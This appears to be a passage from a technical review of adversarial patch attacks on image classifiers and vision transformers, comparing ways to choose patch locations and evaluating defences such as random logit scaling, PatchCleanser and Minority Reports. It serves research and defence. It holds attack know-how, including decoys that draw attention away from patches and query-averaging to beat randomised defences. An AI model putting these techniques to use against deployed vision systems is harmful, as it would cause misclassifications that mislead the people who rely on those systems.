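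A Grad-CAM map is closer to measuring the effect of covering a region than the effect of adding noise to it, because it multiplies gradients by the activations already there. A ResNet-50 averages each final feature map and adds the averages with fixed weights, so before Grad-CAM's ReLU, the scores for a logit divide it exactly among the locations, apart from a constant. But the grid has only 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 image, and the features in each cell also respond to pixels well outside the matching square. The ReLU also gives a score of 0 to regions with evidence against the original class, although strengthening that evidence might be the easiest way for an attacker to change the label.

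Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, use Grad-CAM to place adversarial patches that people are unlikely to notice. They multiply the map for the original class by a measure of how much nearby pixels vary at each location, since changes are harder to see in textured areas. They place the patch where this product, summed over the patch's area, is highest. The attack then optimizes the patch's pattern with white-box access, penalizes visible changes and keeps each pixel's base colour.

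With patches of 84 by 84 pixels, about 14% of the image, IAP made each of four networks classify at least 99.1% of images as "toaster". This is weak evidence that Grad-CAM helps, because older attacks that don't use it also succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of images with patches of that size. Dutta and Zhang's supplementary tables vary the patch's size, the weight of the visibility penalty, the update rule and the number of steps, but not the patch's position. The update rule made the largest difference to visibility. Replacing it with Adam, a standard optimizer, raised the success rate from 99.4% to 100% but made the patch much easier to see. A test of placement would be more informative with patches covering 2% of the image, where IAP's success rate of 72.2% left room for improvement.

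### Grad-CAM from another model

An attacker without the weights can compute Grad-CAM on a substitute model, or surrogate. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested this directly. They placed adversarial patches at the peak of a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map for the target class, at a random position, or at the centre of the image. These are the targeted success rates for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image:

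| Model under attack | Random | Centre | Grad-CAM peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 29.5% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.3% | 98.0% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 22.3% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| Swin-B | 6.7% | 67.8% | 99.3% |

Grad-CAM performed best on five of the six models. It may have failed on ViT-B/32 because of how the patches align with that model's tokens, which are 32 by 32 pixels. A 32-pixel patch at the exact centre of the image covers one token completely, but one centred on a Grad-CAM peak may overlap several tokens without filling any. On the models with 16-pixel tokens, a 32-pixel patch always contains at least one whole token. A 64-pixel patch also does so on ViT-B/32, where Grad-CAM placement succeeded on 99.9% of images with patches of that size.

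Gaps this large are hard to attribute to location alone. Moving the patch raised success on ResNet-50 from about 5% to 98%, whereas *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* found gains of 8 to 13 percentage points from using a segmentation model to choose the location. A likely reason for the larger gaps is that Kazoom and colleagues train a network to generate the patch, and their published training procedure always places it at the Grad-CAM peak. If they used the same trained generator for the other positions, they tested patches in places the generator wasn't trained for. Some of the numbers also look wrong. The random-placement results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 are identical to two decimals, and enlarging the patch at the centre lowered the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 91.5% to 79.7%.

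The attack may also need more than query access. The published training procedure follows the gradient of a loss that includes the victim's probability for the target class, and queries alone don't provide that gradient. Choosing the location is the only step that clearly relies on the surrogate.

Dutta and Zhang's version of IAP for attackers who lack the victim's weights is easier to interpret on this point. It uses a ResNet-50 to choose the patch's location and initial pattern, then refines the pattern with up to 12,000 queries to the victim. Its untargeted success rates were between 89% and 97% on five networks. Again, they report no comparison with a patch in another position.

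### Attention scores

In a vision transformer, each token collects information from the others in proportion to a set of attention weights. Each layer has several parallel sets of weights, called heads. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, score token j in layer l by adding up all the attention it receives:

s_j = Σ a_j, summed over every head and every token that does the attending

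Suppose a layer has one head and three tokens, whose attention weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The tokens receive totals of 1.1, 1.5 and 0.4, so the attack would choose the second token. Fu and colleagues use the fifth layer by default, because tokens in later layers contain so much information from elsewhere in the image that they no longer correspond closely to one part of it.

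Computing this attention score takes one forward pass and no gradient, but the attacker needs access to the model's internals. The score is also the same for every target class, so it can't distinguish a good location for "toaster" from one for "baseball". Mehri (2024) notes in *SkipPLUS* that early work used the last layer's raw attention weights to explain predictions, and that later studies questioned this because attention is only a small part of each transformer block. The weights measure how much one token draws on another, but not what information it takes.

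Patch-Fool attacks the chosen token with white-box access and no limit on its pixel values. To compare ways of choosing the token, Fu and colleagues ran the same attack on 2,500 ImageNet images with tokens picked at random, by attention, or by gradient saliency, which is the average absolute gradient in the token's square. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly after an attack on one square, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

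| Model | Random | Gradient saliency | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| DeiT-Small | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-Base | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

Saliency helped on all three convolutional networks, by 7.6 to 9.5 percentage points. On DeiT-Small it did worse than picking a token at random, and with 2,500 images the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Softmax saturation is one possible reason, since an unlimited change to a token can capture attention in ways the gradient on the clean image doesn't predict.

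Attention gave the best results on all three transformers, but its lead over random choice was only 1.2 to 2.6 points. Part of that lead may be due to chance. In a separate test of which layer to use, attention from the default fifth layer left DeiT-Base with 21.03% accuracy, compared with 22.12% in the table. If both tests used the same settings, results vary by about a point between runs.

Any ranking helps less as the attacker gets more area. With two squares, choosing at random already reduced DeiT-Small's accuracy to 0.36%. With four squares, choosing by saliency did slightly worse than choosing at random even on the convolutional networks, leaving ResNet-50 with 1.04% accuracy instead of 0.60%. This may be because squares with high gradients are often close together or redundant.

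### Attention before and after an attack

The attention a token receives on the clean image is a poor guide to how much it could attract, because the attack can change it. The full version of Patch-Fool optimizes the token both to raise the classification loss and to draw more attention from the rest of the image. Adding the attention objective lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%, a slightly larger drop than came from choosing the token by attention instead of at random. The two objectives can conflict, and accuracy rose to 63.46% when Fu and colleagues added them together without removing the conflicting part of the gradient.

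In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto and colleagues argue that transformers are vulnerable to adversarial patches because an attacker can make every token attend to a single one. Their patches covered 0.5% of the image and reduced some transformers' accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

*DRIFT* (2026), whose title doesn't refer to drift as defined here, measured how an adversarial patch changed attention in a model that controls a robot arm. One area made up 3.5% of the visual tokens but received only 1.7% of the attention from the word for the object the robot had to pick up, so a ranking by clean attention would have put it below average. Once the area held the patch, it received between 28% and 33%. The model doesn't classify images, but it uses the same attention mechanism.

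This freedom of location depends on every token being able to attend to every other. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that some object detectors use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few positions. Attacking such a detector has required two adversarial patches. The first directs the attention of nearby tokens to the second, which carries the harmful pattern. How much a location matters in these models depends partly on which tokens can attend to it.

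### Important regions and vulnerable regions

Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and occlusion maps were designed to find the parts of an image that a prediction relies on. An attacker wants to find where a new pattern would most disrupt the prediction, which may be somewhere else.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, put adversarial patches in the corners of images, where they were unlikely to cover the main object. The patches were 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of each 299 by 299 image, and the model was Inception-v3. In one test, they trained each patch on many images and positions, kept its pixels within the valid range, and placed it in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The model gave the target class in 74.1% of cases. When the pixel values could go outside the valid range, the rate rose to 89%.

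Karmon and colleagues also moved patches with out-of-range pixel values across whole images, testing every second pixel position. On average, the model assigned the target class a probability of at least 0.9 at 83% of positions and stopped predicting the original class at 97%. A strong enough pattern therefore makes location nearly irrelevant. They didn't repeat the test with valid pixel values, where location probably matters more.

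Gradients were no better at finding the patch after an attack. Karmon and colleagues took the attacked images and followed the gradient back towards the original class, or away from the target class, until the prediction changed. They then looked for the 42 by 42 window with the largest accumulated changes. This window overlapped the adversarial patch in at most 0.7% of cases when they ranked windows by their largest single value, and in 0.13% to 5.4% when they ranked them by the sum of their values. A window chosen at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time.

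Only the patch had changed, so restoring its original pixels would have restored the original prediction. Noise removal measures this effect directly, while the gradient describes only small changes around the attacked image. The two methods can therefore give opposite results for the same region.

Dutta and Zhang found something similar with Grad-CAM. In about 70% of IAP's attacked images, the map's peak lay outside the adversarial patch, although the attack had used Grad-CAM to place the patch. The peak was on the patch in the other 30% or so, about twice as often as chance would predict for a patch covering 14% of the image.

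An attacker can also deliberately draw a model's attention away from the region causing an error. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) adds a second patterned area, the decoy, to an image that already contains an adversarial patch. In tests on ImageNet with several vision transformers, the decoys moved the highest attention scores away from the patch to tokens the attacker had chosen, while preserving much of the patch's effect on the prediction. High attention is therefore not a reliable sign that a region is causing an error. The tests used manipulated images, so they don't rule out using attention on a clean image to choose where to start.

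### What each map costs

For 196 squares and one class, the costs compare as follows:

| Map | Access needed | Passes through the model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Internal attention weights | 1 forward |
| Gradient saliency | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and feature maps | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Covering, one fixed fill | Scores | 197 forward |
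| Noise, 10 draws per square | Scores | 1,961 forward |
| Any of these on a surrogate | None | 0 |

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, the noise map takes about 650 times as much computation as gradient saliency. Both measure much the same thing when the noise is weak, so an attacker with the weights has little reason to use weak noise. Covering part of the image may still be worth the computation, because it tests a large change that the gradient can't predict, and Wu and colleagues' shortlist reduces the number of tests from 961 to 30 after one gradient calculation.

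An attacker with only score access can choose where to attack by querying the victim or by borrowing a map from a surrogate. How well a borrowed map works probably depends on how alike the two models are. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* reports that, in complete attacks, adversarial examples made on the transformer CaiT-S fooled another transformer, ViT-B, 79.4% of the time, but a ResNet-50 only 49.7% of the time. Locations may transfer better than complete adversarial patterns, since most models rely on the object itself, but these figures don't measure that.

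An attacker could also combine the two sources by ranking positions with a surrogate's gradient, as Wu and colleagues do with the model's own gradient, and then testing the top 30 on the victim with a grey rectangle. This would take 31 queries, including one for the clean image, and would correct some of the surrogate's errors, but it would miss any good position outside the top 30.

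## Randomised outputs and defences that use the same measurement

Most of the measurements so far assume that a classifier always returns the same scores for the same image. A service can randomise its output, which makes it hard for an attacker to distinguish the effect of adding noise to a region from chance.

If an image's top two classes have logits 2 apart and every other class is negligible, the top class has a probability of 0.88. If the service halves both logits before applying softmax, it reports 0.73, and if it doubles them, it reports 0.98. These differ by 0.25, which is more than noise in most regions would change the output, but the label stays the same.

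The obvious remedy is to average repeated readings of each altered image, again aiming for a standard error of at most a quarter of the effect. The number of readings needed grows with the square of their standard deviation. The table shows this number for a drift of 0.02, excluding readings of the clean image.

| Standard deviation of one reading | Readings per region | Queries for 196 regions |
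|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 3,136 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 19,600 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 78,400 |

Averaging doesn't undo rounding, because a deterministic service returns the same rounded number every time.

### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues turned the example above into a defence. For every query, Random Logit Scaling draws a new positive number m from a uniform distribution and multiplies all the logits by it. If one class was R times as probable as another, it becomes Rᵐ times as probable. The ranking of the classes can't change, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy, and it needs no retraining.

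They tested it with m between 0.5 and 10 and between 0.5 and 1,000, and compared it with defences that randomise other parts of the model. These are success rates against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where one rival defence adds Gaussian noise to every submitted image:

| Attack | No defence | Noise on the input | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
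| Bandit | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| BruSLeAttack, 100 pixels | 100% | 71.0% | 46.8% | 37.3% |

The first four attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.05. BruSLeAttack has to choose which pixels to change, so its results are the most relevant to searching for locations. The input noise lowered the model's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

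When Square Attack succeeded against the wider range, it took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. It seems to have either succeeded almost at once, probably because of the random stripes it starts from, or failed. On CIFAR-10, raising its limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased its success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%.

The wider range works more by hiding the scores than by adding noise. About 99.5% of draws between 0.5 and 1,000 are above 5. With a logit gap of 2, any draw above 5 gives the top class a reported probability above 0.9999, so the attacker learns little more than the label.

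Honest users lose the same information. Expected calibration error measures the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and 0.045 with the wider one. The network classified 95.5% of test images correctly, so a model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would also have an error of 0.045. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that the defence suits services where the label matters more than the confidence.

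Saturation also makes averaging less effective than the first table suggests. Without the defence, a region that lowers the logit gap from 2 to 1.8 reduces the probability by 0.023. With the defence and the narrower range, the same region reduces the average reading by only 0.0035, while single readings have a standard deviation of 0.045. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of that effect takes about 2,750 readings per region, or about 540,000 queries for 196 regions.

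An attack doesn't need such precise measurements, though. Dashtbani and colleagues gave Square Attack the average of several readings at each step, and its success rate on the ResNet-18 climbed:

| Readings per step | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | Weaker input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 97.0% |
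| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.7% |

The last two rows come from a separate test on half as many images, and its settings may differ in other ways. For the narrower range, the average number of queries fell from 5,164 to 974 when the number of readings rose from 10 to 25, which is hard to explain by repetition alone. Still, scaling clearly delays an informed attacker but doesn't stop one, and Dashtbani and colleagues say it offers no guarantee. Scaling also multiplies every gap between logits by the same factor, so the gaps keep their relative sizes. Averaging scores doesn't test whether an attacker could use that.

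Attackers can also exploit defences that falsify scores by a fixed rule. One such defence, AAA, bends the loss into a wave so that an attacker gets stuck in the dips. Dashtbani and colleagues let Square Attack reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress, which raised its success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

### Random labels

Scaling never changes the top class, so it has no effect on label-only measurements such as PAR's, but random labels do affect them. Measuring Sens, the share of its noise that a region must keep, takes seven queries by binary search, and one wrong answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, about 30% of searches include at least one error. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer reduces that to 5%. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, 18% of searches still include an error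 after majority voting.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how much randomised outputs harm HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that relies on binary search. They changed a fixed share of a classifier's labels at random and recorded the median perturbation size on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Size here is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels, and smaller is better for the attacker.

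| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Changing one label in 20 made HopSkipJump's perturbations almost four times as large. The Boundary Attack failed in a similar way.

PopSkipJump avoids this by treating the label as probabilistic. It assumes that the chance of getting the original class follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the original image and the altered one. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the curve's centre, its steepness and the background noise, then queries the point expected to be most informative. It also uses the estimated noise to decide how many queries the next step of the attack needs. In the table, it used fewer than half as many queries as majority voting.

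Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested classifiers that add noise to the input, crop it at random or switch off random parts of the network. Against these classifiers, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same models without randomness. These defences therefore raise the number of queries, sometimes to a million, but don't make the underlying model more robust. The tests used only small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker could probably measure Sens from random labels by fitting the same kind of curve to a single region, with the horizontal axis showing the share of noise kept.

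### Changing the image before the model sees it

A service can also alter the submitted image. Ai and colleagues applied several such changes to finished HardPatch images, which aim to make a vision-language model answer "Unknown". The table gives the average similarity between the models' answers and "Unknown" across three models and three tasks on ImageNet. The average for clean images is 0.451.

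| Change to the image | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Colour distortion | 0.780 |
| Smoothing | 0.759 |
| JPEG compression | 0.755 |
| Patch Diffusion | 0.716 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that HardPatch is robust. The attack keeps between 68% and 84% of its gain over clean images, but every average in the last four rows is below 0.8, the threshold they set for a successful targeted attack. Random rotation also lowered the average on MS-COCO below this threshold, from 0.845 to 0.789. They don't report how many individual images stayed above the threshold, so the success rate under each defence is unknown.

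The tests also apply the defences only after the attack is complete. A service that rotated every query at random would also disturb the sensitivity map, because the model's answer could change even when the attacker covered no part of the image. That might weaken HardPatch more than the tested defences did, or the attacker might learn a pattern that survives rotation.

Adding noise to an image can raise an adversarial patch's success rate. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, combined ten existing adversarial patches with ordinary image noise and tested them on ten classifiers. Gaussian noise raised the patches' average success rate from 7.0% to 27.7% on ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 4.1% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. ResNet-50's accuracy on the patched images changed by much more, falling from 60.9% to 19.7%, so the noise probably caused many errors of its own. The noise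 was meant to imitate poor image quality and wasn't tuned as a defence.

### Covering regions to detect an adversarial patch

A defender can also make the kind of occlusion map an attacker uses. If an adversarial patch is causing an error, covering it should restore the correct label. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can try every position because they have no query limit.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, built a detector this way. To protect 28 by 28 pixel MNIST images against patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels, it works as follows:

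1. Slide a 7 by 7 pixel cover over the image one pixel at a time, and classify the image at each of the 22 × 22 = 484 positions.
2. Arrange the predictions in a grid and look at every 3 by 3 block of neighbouring predictions. A block votes for a class if all nine predictions agree on it, and otherwise abstains.
3. If all the votes are for one class, output that class. If two or more classes receive votes, raise an alarm.

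The cover is two pixels wider than the largest patch, so at least nine neighbouring positions hide the patch completely. The attacker can't influence the predictions at those positions. If they agree on the correct class, that class gets at least one vote, and any vote for another class triggers the alarm.

The final version uses confidence instead of strict agreement. A block votes for a class if the class's average confidence, after dropping the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes more blocks abstain.

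This gives the defender a certificate, which is a proof that, for a particular image, no patch of the assumed size can cause an undetected error. To pass the test, the prediction for every block on the clean image must be the correct class. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one of those predictions stays the same. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls all the others, so some images without a certificate may also be safe.

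McCoyd and colleagues evaluated their defence on CIFAR-10 against a 5 by 5 patch, which covers 2.4% of an image. They could certify 77.6% of images with a threshold that left 78.8% of clean images correctly classified without an alarm. Raising clean accuracy to 92.4% reduced the certified share to 43.8%. The defence hardly worked unless they trained the classifiers on partly covered images.

Minority Reports only detects attacks, so an attacker who wants to stop the system from working can put a patch on every image and trigger constant alarms.

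### Recovering the label with two masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, went further and recovered the correct label. Their defence covers the image twice and works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one completely covers any patch of the assumed size, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image under each mask. If all the predictions agree, output that label.
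3. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second cover.
4. If all the predictions under one of these first masks agree with its original prediction, output that label.
5. If no first mask passes this test, output the most common label from step 2.

The default setting uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. For an image n pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, neighbouring masks are s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/6⌉ pixels apart, and each mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. If the image is 224 by 224 and the patch is 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image's area, then s is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide, about 8% of the area.

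Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". Most masks miss the patch, so the label stays "cat". One mask covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", and another misses it but happens to change the label to "fox". The defence checks these two labels by adding a second mask. The "dog" label stays the same wherever the second mask goes, because the first mask already covers the patch. The "fox" label changes to "dog" when the second mask covers the patch, so the defence rejects "fox" and outputs "dog".

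The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. This rules out an error at each of the three points where the algorithm can stop:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
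- The algorithm can't fall back on a wrong majority, because the mask that hides the patch would then disagree with the majority and pass the second round.

An image qualifies for this certificate more easily when it contains evidence in several places, like the two bananas that misled a ranked attack. It fails if any two masks can together hide the evidence needed to classify it.

The table shows results for a vision transformer that had an accuracy of 84.8% on ImageNet without the defence. A dash means the paper gives no exact number.

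| Largest square patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 by 64 pixels (8%) | – | 46.1% |
| 112 by 112 pixels (25%) | Above 80% | 20.5% |

Against a patch covering 2% of the image, the best earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Certified accuracy holds even against an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the defence and searches every location, so a sensitivity map can't help the attacker on certified images.

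The guarantee depends on the assumed shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 images, allowing any rectangle of up to 1% of the image area, instead of only squares, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. A certificate for one square therefore doesn't cover STROKE's thin lines scattered across the image, or a faint change to every pixel.

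A clean image usually takes 36 passes through the classifier, but one that causes many disagreements can take up to 1,296. The default setting took 0.67 seconds per image. With fewer, larger masks, the time fell to 0.08 seconds and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. In 2025, *PatchDEMUX*, which extends the method to classifiers that give one image several labels, still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels.

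### Defences without a certificate

Adding noise can also help detect an attack. *PASA* (2024) describes a detector that adds Gaussian noise to a submitted image and measures the change in the prediction and in the feature attribution, a map of how much each pixel contributes to the prediction. The detector learns its thresholds from harmless images. It could identify the adversarial images in the paper's tests because they lay far from the decision boundary, so noise changed their predictions unusually little.

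Some attacks, such as PAR and the Boundary Attack, leave an image close to the decision boundary. They remove noise until the image is only just misclassified, so a little extra noise could easily change the prediction. A detector that looks only for unusual stability might miss these images. The right amount of noise for a detector to add also depends on the data. *PASA* uses a spread of 0.005 for MNIST and 0.15 for CIFAR-10.

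Several newer defences try to find the adversarial patch directly instead of covering every possible position. Using attention to find it is risky because decoys can draw attention elsewhere. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) looks for recurring patterns, or concepts, in a network's internal activations. It scores each concept by how much of the variation in the output that concept explains, then blurs the 5% of pixels that most strongly activate each of the top two concepts. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size.

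They tested this on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using images that had fooled an undefended ResNet-50. The last column gives the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues reported for their own ResNet with 36 masks.

| Patch area | Concept-based masking | PatchCleanser, rerun with fewer masks | PatchCleanser, original certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 96.4% |
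| 2% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| 3% | 95.9% | 90.3% | 93.5% |

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that their method, concept-based masking, is better than PatchCleanser, but they had cut PatchCleanser's mask setting from six to three, which makes each mask larger. PatchCleanser's original certified figures are all higher than those measured in the rerun, although the original figures come from a different network and set of images. The certified figures are also lower bounds that hold against any attacker. Mehrotra and colleagues tested concept-based masking only against attacks that were not designed to evade it, and they acknowledge that a patch designed to manipulate the concepts might do so.

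In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compare the statistics of each token in a vision transformer with those of clean images, rather than measuring changes in the output. Their defence then applies random transformations to the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight. Against adversarial patches of 40 by 40 pixels on ImageNet, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% on clean images. When they designed patches to look statistically normal and survive the transformations, accuracy fell by up to 15% from the clean baseline.

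Some of the paper's other results are unreliable. One accuracy is printed as 100.3%, and the rows for attacks with two, three and four patches repeat the numbers for a different attack with a single patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also claim to beat PatchCleanser by comparing their 78.8% with its 62.1%. But the 78.8% is accuracy against one particular attack, while the 62.1% is guaranteed against every patch of the assumed size.
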